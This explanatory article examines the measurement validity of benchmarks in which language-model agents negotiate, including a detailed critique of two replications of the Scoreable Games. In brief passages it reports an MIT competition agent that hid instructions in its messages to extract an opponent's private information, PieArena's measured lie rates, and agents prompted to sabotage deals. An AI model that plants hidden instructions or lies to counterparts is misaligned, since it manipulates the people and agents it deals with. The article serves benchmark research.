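# Measurement validity of benchmarks in which language models negotiate with each other

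## How a negotiation benchmark turns conversations into scores

A negotiation benchmark, or arena, is a fixed set of bargaining scenarios in which agents negotiate with each other for a score. An agent is a large language model with its instructions, private information and any tools, acting for one side. Researchers run the same scenarios many times with different models in each role, calculate what each side gained, and publish a table ranking the models by how well they bargain. Some also count how often the agents bluff, lie or make friendly remarks. The scenarios come mostly from economics and from business-school teaching, where students have long negotiated over invented prices and job offers.

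Benchmark scores matter more now that agents have begun to bargain for people and firms. In December 2025, Claude models traded the belongings of employees at Anthropic, their developer, and struck 186 deals, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by October 2026 the company was consulting law firms about norms for agents that negotiate prices and salaries. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that in a later Anthropic trial with 201 employees, an agent running on the larger Opus model scored 0.12 points above one running on the smaller Haiku, while an instruction to be ruthless rather than cooperative added only 0.02. Users therefore have good reason to want a reliable ranking of models.

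### A seller, a buyer and a price of 55

The simplest scenario has one seller, one buyer and one object. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the object cost the seller 40 units of play money to make and is worth 60 to the buyer, and each side knows only its own figure. These figures are the reservation values, the worst terms each side should accept given what it gets without a deal. The seller should refuse anything below 40, and the buyer anything above 60. The difference, 20, is the surplus, which is the total the two sides can gain from a deal.

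Suppose a seller with a reservation value of 40 and a buyer with a reservation value of 60 agree on a price of 55. The seller gains 55 − 40 = 15 and the buyer gains 60 − 55 = 5, so the seller gets 75% of the surplus of 20 and the buyer gets 25%. In general, if the seller's reservation value is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and the price is *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) and the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). The price affects how the surplus is split but not its total, which is 20 whether they agree on 41 or 59. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar game. The surplus is split evenly when the price is the midpoint of the two reservation values, here 50.

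Getting a trustworthy score from a conversation takes a fair amount of setup, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Its scenarios start from real listings on Craigslist and Amazon. For each item, a program draws reservation values at random around past prices. Each agent then receives private instructions that state its role, its own reservation value, the formula for its payoff and the actions it can take. The instructions also advise it to open aggressively, concede in shrinking steps and walk away from bad terms. A good score therefore partly reflects how well a model follows advice, and the paper treats adherence to instructions as a prerequisite for everything else it measures.

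The seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. On each turn, an agent writes reasoning that the other side never sees, then takes up to three actions, such as sending a message, making an offer, accepting, or quitting. Agents make offers separately from chat because a program can't reliably tell whether a message like "I saw one of these go for 50" is an offer, a hypothetical, or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore count a deal only when one agent registers an offer through the dedicated action and the other accepts it. Bianchi and colleagues have the agents put their proposals between tags so that a program can extract them.

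If an agent quits or the rounds run out, the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called an impasse. Each side then gets whatever it would have had without negotiating. In the 40/60 game that is nothing, but a job candidate with a rival offer still has that offer.

If the seller needs at least 60 and the buyer will pay at most 40, an impasse is the only sensible outcome. In a third of the listings in the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, the seller's cost likewise exceeds the most the buyer will pay. On those listings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, selling to OpenAI's o3, accepted a price below its own cost in 11.5% of negotiations. A benchmark that scored agents only on how often they agree would count those sales as successes.

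Once a program has recorded the deal, the score can depend heavily on the choice of payoff formula. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) divides the seller's profit by the gap between cost and list price, rather than the gap between cost and the buyer's value. With a list price of 100, our deal at 55 would score 15/60, or 25%, where the surplus formula gives 75%. Bianchi and colleagues report win rates as well as average payoffs. A win rate counts 55 the same as 51, because the seller comes out ahead at either price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, also reports how much of the gain remains after a penalty for delay. If each round of delay reduced the value by 5%, a surplus of 20 reached four rounds late would be worth about 16.3.

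### More issues and more parties

A price game has a fixed surplus, but in a multi-issue game the parties settle several terms together, and the terms they choose change how much there is to share. Suppose an employer would gain 10 from an early start date and the candidate would lose 4. Agreeing to it adds 6 to the joint gain, and a slightly higher salary can leave both better off. Finding terms that increase the surplus is called value creation, and taking a larger share of it is called value claiming. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school cases, measures the two separately, which matters because an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. An agent that claims 75% of a surplus of 12 gets 9, which is less than the 10 it would get from half of a surplus of 20.

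Negotiators can do badly in more ways when there are more than two parties. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the seller can message three buyers with hidden budgets, so the researchers track both the price and whether the seller made a deal with the buyer with the largest budget. In the Scoreable Games, the benchmark that two teams later tried to replicate, several parties have to settle several issues at once.

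### From payoffs to a ranking

A single payoff is a poor measure of a model because it also depends on the opponent, the role and luck. Researchers therefore average payoffs over many negotiations, both between different models (cross-play) and between copies of the same model (mirror-play). Bergemann and colleagues had five models released in 2025 each play both roles against all five, including itself. They ran the resulting 25 pairings on the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations.

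Averaging scores across runs requires deciding how to count impasses. Suppose Seller A reaches 55 in eight of ten runs of the 40/60 game and fails to agree in the other two, while Seller B closes all ten at 53. Across completed deals, A averages 75% of the surplus and B averages 65%. If each impasse counts as zero, A's average drops to 60%, behind B's. Bergemann and colleagues account for impasses by multiplying the surplus share in completed deals by the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. They calculate this ranking score over the listings where a worthwhile deal exists.

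By that score, o3 comes first in both roles, with 46.3% as buyer and 73.6% as seller, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second in both. Below them, the order depends on the role. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is third of five as a buyer and last as a seller. Which model ranks third overall therefore depends on how much weight each role gets.

Mirror-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself, helps show how much the role affects the result. When o3 plays itself, the seller gets 67.7% of the surplus in completed deals. Both sides are equally skilled, so the gap must come from the role and how o3 plays it. Copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly, with 48.5% going to the buyer and 51.5% to the seller. A tournament in which one model was the seller more often than another would therefore inflate that model's score, by an amount that differs from model to model.

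*TERMS-Bench* (2026) has every agent negotiate with the same simulated counterpart and reuses the same random draws each time. Unlike in a tournament, an agent's score therefore does not depend on which other agents take part. However, the score measures bargaining against that one simulator and may not carry over to bargaining against other language models.

### Payoffs, rankings and counts of tactics

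A benchmark can use the same set of transcripts to calculate payoffs, rank models and measure how often they use each tactic, but confidence in one of these results doesn't justify confidence in the others.

The benchmark calculates payoffs from the recorded terms. The payoffs are wrong when the program records terms that the agents never agreed on, or when the formula rewards something other than what the client would want.

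A ranking can be wrong even if every payoff is correct. As sellers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash place third and fourth in the tournament, with averages of 54.9% and 54.7% over 2,000 negotiations each. If individual results have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. The 25-point figure is assumed, and it is probably low because impasses count as zero. With that much uncertainty, the 0.2-point gap between the models doesn't show which is the better seller.

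A tactic frequency is the share of negotiations or messages in which a reader of the transcript finds a behaviour, such as a false claim. The reader is often an LLM judge, a language model that assigns scores or labels. *PieArena*, for example, uses such a judge to measure lie rates, which were about 11% for xAI's Grok 4 and about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the seller in the 40/60 game, whose true limit is 40, writes "I can't go below 52", whether this counts as a lie, a bluff or ordinary haggling depends on the judge's definition. A strict definition would count most sellers as liars. The payoff from a deal at 55 is the same whichever label the judge picks.

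### Reliability, construct validity and external validity

Psychologists developed a vocabulary for these problems because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 445 language-model benchmarks, treating each one as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. For an arena, the phenomenon might be negotiating ability, with the 40/60 game as the task, the share of the surplus as the metric, and "model A negotiates better than model B" as the claim.

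Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two agents that settle on a price of 55 in one run may settle on 48 in the next, which lowers the seller's share from 75% to 40%. The usual remedy is to run more negotiations and report the uncertainty, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

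Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. In about 20% of its price games in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, the older model GPT-3.5 appears to have read the note that the object cost 40 to produce as an order to sell it for exactly 40. A low payoff in those games is evidence about the model's reading comprehension and provides almost no evidence about its bargaining, even if repeated runs give the same result.

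*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction between a reliable benchmark and a sound estimate of a capability. However, it classifies contamination (the presence of test scenarios or their solutions in a model's training data) as a reliability problem. That seems wrong for bargaining games, because a model that has memorised a scenario could get the same inflated score on every run.

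External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, here in deployed negotiations. An agent might bargain well enough under an arena's rules to take 75% of the surplus from every other model, and still do badly for a shop that uses it. Clubic describes a competition at MIT in which one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed its opponent to reveal private information. An arena where no agent attempts this does not test how a top-ranked model would cope with it.

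The table places some typical errors at the step of the pipeline where they enter.

| Step | Typical error | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The model met the game or its solution in training | Construct validity |
| Scenario | Payoffs are exact, while a real client's wishes are vague | External validity |
| Private instructions | The model misreads its role, or the wording suits one model better | Construct validity |
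| Messages | The same agents produce a different conversation on each run | Reliability |
| Recorded deal | The parser takes a passing remark for an offer | Construct validity |
| Payoff | The formula ignores impasses, delay or the buyer's true value | Construct validity |
| Average | Too few negotiations for the size of the gap | Reliability |
| Ranking | The opponents differ from those the agent will meet in use | External validity |
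| Tactic count | The judge's definition of a lie differs from the reader's | Construct validity |
| Tactic count | The judge labels the same transcript differently on a second reading | Reliability |

Running more negotiations reduces only random error. If a parser misreads one deal in ten, always in the seller's favour, a score based on 15,000 negotiations will be precise but will still overstate how well sellers did.

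## One benchmark replicated twice: the Scoreable Games

Several of these errors occur together in the Scoreable Games, a benchmark that two teams have rerun and examined in detail. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted it from a 1980s role-play exercise for teaching negotiation. They described it in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) and published the paper's final version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

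### Six parties, five issues and 720 possible deals

In the base game, a company called SportCo wants to build a harbour sports park. It negotiates with the Department of Tourism, the Environmental League, the local labour union, the mayor and a group of other cities. The six parties have to agree on the size of a federal loan, whether to build on water or land, how far to protect wildlife, how much to compensate the other cities, and how many jobs to reserve for union members. Each issue has three to five options, and a deal consists of one option per issue, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals.

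Each party has a private score sheet that assigns points to the options, with 100 for its ideal deal. It also has a minimum score, or reservation value, which it gets if the talks fail. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum. SportCo and the Department of Tourism must be among them, so each has a veto.

The table compares two deals, using the score sheets that Abdelnabi and colleagues published. Both include the largest loan, a mix of water and land sites, measures to improve the environment and a mid-sized compensation payment. They differ only in the ratio of union to non-union jobs.

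| Party | Minimum | Score with a 1:1 ratio | Score with a 2:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SportCo (veto) | 55 | 63 | 58 |
| Department of Tourism (veto) | 65 | 65 | 63 |
| Other cities | 31 | 40 | 42 |
| Environmental League | 50 | 77 | 77 |
| Mayor | 30 | 64 | 70 |
| Labour union | 50 | 81 | 91 |
| Total | | 390 | 401 |

The 1:1 deal satisfies everyone. The 2:1 deal gives the parties more points in total, but it fails because the Department of Tourism is two points short. Of the 720 deals, 55 pass, so a deal picked at random would pass 7.6% of the time. Twelve of the 55 satisfy all six parties.

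SportCo opens with a preset proposal. The agents then take 24 turns, in four rounds of random order, and each agent sees only the last six public messages. On its turn, an agent reasons in a private scratchpad, writes a public answer and leaves itself a plan for its next turn. After the last turn, SportCo proposes the final deal. Instead of the other agents voting on it, a program looks up their scores and accepts for every party whose minimum is met.

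With the best prompt Abdelnabi and colleagues found, groups of six GPT-4 agents ended with a passing deal in 81% of games and a unanimous one in 33%. With the best of the prompts tried on GPT-3.5, the rates were 20% and 8%. The paper reports 20 runs per experiment, but 20 runs cannot produce a rate of 81%, while 17 successes in 21 runs would round to 81%.

### Two replications from Amsterdam

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam reran the benchmark with the original code. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková et al., 2025) tested ten models with ten games each. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis et al., 2026) tested fourteen models with twenty games each. The second team stored the weights of the larger models at reduced precision to fit them on the available hardware.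 Both teams used the cheaper GPT-4o mini instead of rerunning GPT-4, and compared their results with the published GPT-4 figures.

Larger models again mostly did better than smaller ones, and many small models could not keep to the required format. In tests by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and 95% on the base game, which leaves little room to separate stronger models on that game.

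The success rates did not replicate well. GPT-4o mini passed 80% of its base games in one replication and 55% in the other, though with so few runs the gap could be due to chance. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 65% in the original to 30%, and Llama 2 13B from 57% to 30%, but the reduced precision may explain part of both drops. García and colleagues could not score Llama 2 13B because 80% of its games broke down, mostly because the model produced long, irrelevant monologues.

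### The order of models changes with the game

The benchmark has a base game, a rewritten version with the same scores but new names, and three other games with their own stories and score sheets. Abdelnabi and colleagues had published results on all five games only for GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added results for three more models. The table shows the percentage of games that ended with a passing deal.

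| Game | GPT-4 (original) | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 | 85 | 80 | 55 |
| Base, rewritten | 86 | 95 | 60 | 55 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 80 | 25 | 35 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 80 | 0 | 55 |

Mistral-Small scores 80% on the base game and GPT-4o mini scores 55%, but on Game 3 Mistral-Small scores 0% and GPT-4o mini 55%, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different model depending on the game. Averaged over the five games, the two nearly tie, at 41% for Mistral-Small and 43% for GPT-4o mini, but without Game 3 Mistral-Small is clearly ahead. The hardest game also differs by model. GPT-4 does worst on Game 1, Mistral-Small on Game 3, and both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini on Game 2.

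Mistral-Small scored zero on Game 3, although SportCo proposed a passing deal at some point in half of its runs. It never did so in the final proposal, which is the only one that counts. García and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini on the same game. SportCo proposed a passing deal at some point in 90% of their runs but ended with one in only 10%, compared with 55% in the other replication. This 45-point difference between two teams running the same model on the same game is larger than many of the gaps between models. The success rates alone don't show whether the failures at the last step come from poor judgement about when to stop looking for improvements or from how each team's prompts and code handled the final turn.

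Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using the benchmark to compare models objectively. That seems right for a single overall ranking, but a narrower claim, such as that Qwen2.5-72B does better than GPT-4o mini, holds in all five games.

More games would help only if they differed in the right ways. The benchmark includes a prompt for generating new games, but when the team ran it ten times with GPT-4, all ten games were about construction projects. After the team removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the model also produced negotiations over a military budget and a conference. It remains unclear which features of a game make it hard for a particular model. The published games have similar numbers of passing deals, so that number does not explain the differences in difficulty.

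### Sixteen versions of the prompt

Abdelnabi and colleagues broke the agents' private reasoning into steps and tested which ones helped. An agent might calculate its score for earlier proposals, infer what the others want, generate three candidate deals, or write a plan for its next turn. GPT-4 passed 15% of games with all the steps and 81% with only the inference and planning steps. The team then used that best GPT-4 prompt for the Llama, Gemini and Mixtral models. GPT-3.5's published result comes from the prompt with all the steps, and the team did not report its result with GPT-4's best prompt.

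A prompt tuned on one model may put others at a disadvantage. To find out how much, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested two models with every combination of the four steps switched on or off, 16 configurations in all. Results ranged from 5% to 65% for GPT-4o mini and from 80% to 95% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Qwen2.5-72B was therefore ahead under every prompt, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 percentage points. Other comparisons could reverse depending on the prompt. With all the steps included, GPT-4o mini passed 60% of games in this replication and 70% in the other, far above the 15% that GPT-4 had passed with the same steps. With only the inference and planning steps, GPT-4's 81% is at least as high as GPT-4o mini's figure in either replication. A table with results from only this second prompt would not show the reversal.

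The two replications also disagree about whether the reasoning steps help. García and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did worst without any of them, at 30%, and concluded that structured reasoning is essential. In the sixteen-way test, the same model did best without them, at 65%. The original prompts for these comparisons were not available, so each team reconstructed them with different wording. That difference may explain some of the disagreement, as may the small samples. Either way, the evidence that the steps help this model is weak.

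### Does the game need negotiation?

The most damaging result for the benchmark comes from a single-agent test. García and colleagues gave the SportCo agent the shared description of the game, its own private score sheet and the opening deal, and had it propose a final deal without communicating with the other parties. The agent answered immediately in one version and revised its reasoning over six calls in another.

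With GPT-4o mini, the lone agent passed 90% of base games in one call and 80% in six, compared with 80% for six agents negotiating. Qwen 2.5 32B passed in both solo versions, where the negotiating group passed 60%. (The solo output of Qwen 2.5 32B is the same every time, so its result is a yes or no and not a rate.)

This is possible because SportCo can guess most of what matters from the game's description before anyone speaks. According to the issue texts, the Environmental League fears damage to dolphins and sea lions, and the other cities want compensation. In the original experiments, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents to guess every party's preferred options before any interaction, and the agents got 61% right.

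The scoring makes it easier to succeed by guessing, because SportCo only has to find one of the passing deals and gets no extra credit for a better one. García and colleagues also found that most passing deals in the base game can't be improved for one party without harming another. In Game 3 that was true of only 34 of the 89 passing deals, so the agents could often have improved a passing deal for some party at no one's expense, but doing so would not have changed the success rate.

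The conversation can still affect the score. Under the prompt with all the reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini passed only 30% of games alone, compared with 70% for the group. When Abdelnabi and colleagues kept GPT-4 as SportCo but had GPT-3.5 play the parties that stood to benefit from the project, success fell from 81% to 62%, so messages from the other agents can evidently sway SportCo. But the solo results show that a high score does not require useful messages, which undermines the claim that the score measures communication.

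A simple rule-based procedure that uses no language model raises a different doubt. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' version, the parties start from a random deal and take turns changing it, with SportCo going last. Each party goes through the issues from most to least important, picks its best option on each, and stops once the deal reaches that party's minimum. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce the published results, partly because the original paper doesn't define importance precisely, so they wrote a version that goes through the issues in random order. Each cell below gives the percentage of passing deals, then the percentage of unanimous ones.

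| Game | GPT-4 | Original procedure | Random-order procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 / 33 | 37 / 28 | 63 / 47 |
| Game 1 | 65 / 10 | 46 / 22 | 79 / 70 |
| Game 2 | 70 / 40 | 62 / 20 | 68 / 58 |
| Game 3 | 86 / 81 | 79 / 28 | 83 / 82 |

The original procedure beats GPT-4 on unanimous deals in Game 1. The random-order version beats GPT-4 on unanimous deals in every game, though by only one point in Game 3, and on passing deals in Game 1. GPT-4 leads on passing deals in the other three games.

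This comparison favours the procedure more than it may appear to. In the procedure, each party reads its own scores without error, whereas language models sometimes add them up wrongly or propose deals below their own minimum. The procedure also involves a crude kind of bargaining, because every party gets to alter the deal in its own favour and stops when it has enough. The comparison therefore shows that the parties can often succeed without persuasion, arguments or any model of what the others want, but not that they can succeed without any exchange.

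García and colleagues suggest that the game mostly measures how well a model infers a compromise from the set-up and follows the format. Their solo results support this, at least for the two models they tested. Real negotiators need to infer compromises, but a model could be excellent at this and still give away far too much when a counterpart pushes back.

### Faults in the code

The original study reports how often agents leaked their private scores, as judged by GPT-4 from their public answers. Much of this leakage was a formatting problem. The code uses tags to separate an agent's public answer from its private reasoning. When a model left out the tags, the code sent its entire output, including the scratchpad, to the other agents, and the judge recorded a leak.

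Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed the code to tolerate small formatting errors and to stop a game when it could find no valid public answer. Measured leakage fell from 69.42% to zero for Llama 3 8B and from 44.62% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these leaks, the model had failed to mark where the secret part ended, so the original figures could have misled readers into thinking that small models are bad at keeping secrets.

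The repair also changed the models' success rates. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 65% to 44%, which the team attributes to agents losing access to each other's private reasoning. But Phi-3.5-mini rose from 10% to 35%, so lost information can't explain all of the changes. The new percentages leave out games that the code had to stop. Llama 2 13B's rate of 8.33% is one success in the 12 remaining games, and it would be 5% if the eight stopped games counted as failures.

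Two other faults make success rates too high. The evaluation script lowered SportCo's minimum score by 10 points in every game, although under the agents' instructions SportCo gets those 10 points only as a bonus when all parties agree. Based on the published score sheets, this raises the number of passing deals in the base game from 55 to 108. The script also scored SportCo's last readable proposal as the final deal if it couldn't read the actual final proposal, so a group could get credit for a good deal it had proposed earlier. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected both faults.

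García and colleagues also found that the code ignored the tags meant to mark a proposed deal and searched the whole public answer, so it could miss an agent's choice if the agent wrote out the size of a loan instead of the option's label. The code also set no random seed, so the original runs can't be repeated exactly.

They report 77 passing deals in the base game and treat the original figure of 55 as a bug. However, the score sheets give 55 under the stated rule, and 77 if SportCo's unanimity bonus counts towards its minimum. The two teams may therefore have used different definitions of success on the same game, which would make their percentages harder to compare.

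Carrasco Pollo and colleagues think the bugs are minor and do not invalidate the original results, but could cause problems when testing weaker models. This is convincing for leakage, because GPT-4 followed the format and leaked nothing. It is less clear for the lowered minimum and the substituted final deal, since both could have raised GPT-4's score too, if the published figures came from that version of the script. Abdelnabi and colleagues released their transcripts, so rescoring them under the written rule would show how much of the 81% remains.

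### When an adversary raises the success rate

In the original study, Abdelnabi and colleagues also told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the deal. In the adversarial games, the Environmental League is the saboteur. It either picks its own victim (untargeted) or is told to work against the labour union (targeted). The original study reported that agents follow such instructions and that the group does worse. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues call this claim verified, but their results support only part of it. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in success.

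| Variant | GPT-4 (original) | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 85 | 55 |
| Environmental League greedy | 57 | 95 | 80 |
| SportCo greedy | 27 | 50 | 45 |
| Two beneficiary parties greedy | 65 | 75 | 95 |
| All greedy | 26 | 15 | 50 |
| Adversary, untargeted | 63 | 85 | 90 |
| Adversary, targeted | 58 | 85 | 70 |

Individual scores change as expected. A greedy Environmental League keeps a higher score than a cooperative one, and the labour union does worse when it is the target. The group's success rate does not follow expectations. With GPT-4o mini, an untargeted adversary raised it from 55% to 90% (from 11 to 18 of 20 games). With Qwen2.5-72B, neither kind of adversary changed it.

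The other replication adds only a little support for the same conclusion. García and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini went from 70% to 90% with an untargeted adversary and stayed at 70% with a targeted one, but with ten runs, that rise is two games.

One possible reason is that the saboteur's demands suit a party with a veto. The Department of Tourism gets 20 or 25 points for the two options that protect wildlife and nothing for the one that allows permanent damage. As a result, 52 of the 55 passing deals include some protection. By pushing hard for wildlife, the Environmental League may be steering SportCo towards deals that pass. Giving the adversarial role to a different party would test this. For the greedy version, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties respond by conceding earlier or forming a broader coalition, which could also be true.

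Even GPT-4's fall in success under sabotage is uncertain, because the adversarial games used a stricter test. Abdelnabi and colleagues count a deal in these games as a success only if it satisfies all five parties other than the saboteur. By the score sheets, 32 deals do so, compared with 55 that pass the ordinary rule. In the cooperative games, 81% of final deals satisfied at least five parties and 33% satisfied all six, so the share that would have passed the stricter test lies between those figures. The adversarial results of 63% and 58% are also in that range, so sabotage may have had no effect on GPT-4's success.

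Carrasco Pollo and colleagues define success only by the ordinary rule. If they applied that rule to the adversarial games, their columns measure something different from GPT-4's. If their code used the stricter rule, the rise for GPT-4o mini is even more surprising.

Greed lowers success for all three models when SportCo is the greedy party. This makes sense because SportCo writes the final proposal and can insist on terms that the other parties must refuse.

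## What negotiating ability means and what payoffs measure

The Scoreable Games reward every passing deal equally, while other benchmarks reward a high price, a large joint gain or a refusal to accept bad terms. Each is reasonable to want from a negotiator, but a model that does well at one can do badly at another.

### Five definitions and two agents

The simplest definition of negotiating ability is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal when a worthwhile one exists. Two others are value claiming, which is how much an agent gains for itself, and value creation, which is how much the two sides gain together. *PieArena* measures value creation by dividing the joint gain by the largest joint gain the scenario allows. A fourth definition is whether the agent refuses terms worse than its reservation value. A fifth is the counterpart's satisfaction, which matters if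 the two sides will deal with each other again.

In an invented example, two agents, Firm and Flexible, each handle ten negotiations where a worthwhile deal exists and ten where none does. Firm closes seven of the first ten, gaining 9 each time while the counterpart gains 3. Flexible closes all ten, gaining 8 each time while the counterpart gains 12. But Flexible also signs three deals it should have refused, losing 10 on each.

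| Definition | Firm | Flexible | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate where a worthwhile deal exists | 70% | 100% | Flexible |
| Share of the surplus in worthwhile deals | 75% | 40% | Firm |
| Total surplus per worthwhile deal | 12 | 20 | Flexible |
| Bad deals signed, out of ten chances | 0 | 3 | Firm |
| Counterpart's rating, out of 7 | 3 | 6 | Flexible |
| Client's average gain, first ten negotiations | 6.3 | 8.0 | Flexible |
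| Client's average gain, all twenty | 3.15 | 2.5 | Firm |

The last two rows show that the client's earnings don't establish which negotiator is better either. Flexible earns more as long as fewer than about 36% of the negotiations are hopeless, and the benchmark's designer chooses how many are hopeless.

In the bilateral-trade tournament, Bergemann and colleagues' ranking score leaves out listings where no worthwhile deal exists. GPT-4.1's third place among the five sellers therefore doesn't reflect its sales below cost on those listings, which it made more often than any other model, in 2.3% of negotiations. That figure is an average over five opponents, and GPT-4.1's 11.5% rate against o3 accounts for all of it, so it must have made no such sales to the other four. Without o3 in the tournament, its rate would have been zero.

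Real models also rank differently depending on how negotiating ability is defined. Among the same five sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deal rate (91.7%) but the second-highest share of the surplus in completed deals (72.6%). In *PieArena*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating a job offer reached 80.0% of the largest possible joint gain, significantly less than the 87.4% that pairs of business students reached. Yet the same model is in the leading group when different models compete over several issues. The different scenarios may explain part of this, but the measures also differ, since the competitive ranking uses each side's share of the joint gain, regardless of its size.

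Training experiments give stronger evidence that reaching agreement and claiming value are separate abilities. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then brought the deal rate back up but reversed some of the gain in surplus share. If both measures reflected a single skill, they should have risen together.

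Other researchers define the ability by what a negotiator must do during the negotiation. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) describes an earlier division of the ability into understanding the context, writing strategically appropriate messages, and theory of mind (working out what the other side knows and wants). *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) lists following strategic prompts and keeping up a coherent dialogue among the skills that bargaining reveals. These definitions make following instructions part of the ability, whereas someone who wants to know how well a model haggles would treat it as a source of measurement error.

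Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining what a benchmark is meant to measure and measuring each component of it separately. In their review, 78.2% of benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

### How to tell bargaining from general capability

Psychologists check whether a new test agrees with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and is independent of measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). A bargaining score should therefore agree well with scores from other bargaining games and much less well with scores on a chemistry exam. Only 35.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena.

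Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because larger models do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores produce one dominant factor, which appears to be a proxy for model size. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if the benchmarks measure different skills.

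Bargaining scores also rise with model size. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, haggle over consumer products with each other and with DeepSeek-R1. The larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and kept prices higher as sellers. They may be better bargainers, or they may just be better at reading instructions and comparing numbers. To separate these explanations, a study would have to test whether bargaining scores predict results in other negotiations better than model size and exam scores do.

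### What the buy-and-sell game measures

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compared six older models' win rates in the 40/60 game with their published scores on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and tests of mathematics and coding. The models played 1,737 rounds. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. A price of exactly 50 was a draw, as was a failure to agree within ten turns.

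| Model | MMLU | GPQA | Wins as seller | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 53.6 | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 46.2 | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 88.5 | 59.1 | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.4 | – | 8% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.9 | – | 5% | 42% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that models with higher benchmark scores generally negotiate better, but they don't report a correlation. Their figures imply a correlation of 0.73 between wins as a seller and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, across the five models with an MMLU score. For the same five models, the correlation between wins as a seller and wins as a buyer is 0.71. If the game measured a bargaining ability distinct from general capability, wins as a seller should correlate clearly more strongly with wins as a buyer than with MMLU scores.

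Five models are far too few to establish this, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The GPQA scores even suggest the opposite, because of the three models with a score, DeepSeek-Chat has the highest but won least often as a seller. The exam scores also come from comparison websites, so the models may not have taken the tests under the same conditions.

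Jeon and colleagues stress one exception, GPT-4-Turbo, which does well on exams but won only 8% of its games as a seller. They take this as a sign that exams miss social and strategic skills. They could be right, but the same model won 48% of its games as a buyer, so its poor results as a seller apparently don't reflect a general weakness at bargaining.

The instructions may also explain some of the differences. The researchers gave each agent one of seven personas, including a competitive one, an altruistic one told to put the other side first, and a control with no assigned personality. Competitive sellers won 65% of their games and altruistic sellers 15%. A model's overall win rate averages over these personas, so a model that obeys an instruction to be generous scores lower. Each model's win rate under the control persona alone would be much better evidence about bargaining, but the published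 tables break results down by model and by persona separately.

Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have had an even more basic problem. Its average price as a seller was 40.07, including 16 wins above 50, so its price in the games it lost must have averaged less than 40, its own production cost. It may have been acting altruistically, or it may have mistaken the cost for a target, as GPT-3.5 appears to have done in the original version of the game. Asking each model beforehand whether a sale at 38 would make a profit would help distinguish these explanations.

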